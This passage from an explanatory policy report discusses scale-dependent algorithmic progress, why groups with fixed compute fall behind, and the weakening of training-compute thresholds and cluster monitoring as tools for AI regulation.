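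Large models may also benefit from improvements that do little for small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which dividing a model into specialised parts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 10^25. In practice, the switch to transformers helped larger models more. A study that follows ever larger models would therefore show continuing progress even if nobody had invented anything since the switch.

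Davidson thinks the effect only slightly weakens the case that AI could rapidly accelerate its own development, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the scale of training changes little in that time. The effect is a bigger problem for predictions about small projects. Someone who wants to train on 16 chips needs improvements that work at that scale, and Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test whether the rate of improvement is the same for small runs.

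The best models improve by about 0.55 points a year on the scale that Ho and colleagues use, and better methods alone would provide about 0.3 of that. A group whose compute stayed constant would therefore fall about 0.25 points further behind each year, even if it learned of every new method. By the time it could train a model equal to the best of 2026, governments and large companies would have much better ones for defence.

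How much stronger AI systems would help depends on the danger. They might protect people from a weaker system that spreads false information or looks for security flaws, but they might not help in time if an ability is dangerous whenever it appears and attackers have the advantage. A larger competitor could also lose its lead if a small group found Byrnes's algorithm, because the group would not be following the same path.

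### What compute thresholds still measure

The same trends make training compute a worse guide to which models are dangerous. When officials drafted the European Union's AI Act, the first stage of training used 90–99% of the total compute, and more compute usually meant a more capable model. Epoch AI and staff from Google DeepMind explained why this no longer holds as well. To make o1, OpenAI probably added less than 10% to the compute used to train GPT-4o, mostly to teach it to reason. On a test of graduate-level science questions, o1 scored 77%, compared with 48% for GPT-4o.

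Radar Digital reports a similar pattern in Kaplan's figures. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, predicted text almost equally well after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. A rule that limited only the first stage would also encourage companies to put more effort into the second.

Distillation creates another gap, because a model trained on a larger model's outputs benefits from compute that regulators may not count. In an early example, a small language model kept 97% of the larger model's abilities but took only 3% as much compute to train. Developers can also give a finished model new abilities by adding tools, which don't increase its training compute.

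Epoch AI still sees a use for compute thresholds. Before training starts, a company knows roughly how much compute it will use, and an auditor can check the total afterwards. The most capable models will also probably still come from the companies that spend the most. A threshold can therefore help regulators choose which models to examine, even if it doesn't measure what those models can do.

Anthropic has concluded that the existing American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is too high. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that this threshold alone would miss some strong models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026 the company has recommended 10^25 FLOP for large developers. It believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the lower threshold would probably bring more of its models than theirs under the rules.

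If methods become 6 times more efficient each year, progress would cancel out a tenfold reduction in the compute threshold in about 15 months. At 60 times a year, this would take less than seven months. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2023, but each reduction would extend the rules to more universities and small companies whose work is harmless.

The falling requirements also affect agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. backslashN cites Plan A, a proposal under which laboratories could safely publish their algorithms because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan's designers had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Publishing the algorithms would shorten the pause further, because small groups would not have to rediscover them.

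Epoch AI suggests that governments could also regulate whole organisations. This would cover a company that runs thousands of experiments but keeps each training run below the threshold. It would not help with a small group that rents chips under several names and copies a published method, unless the rental companies compared their records.
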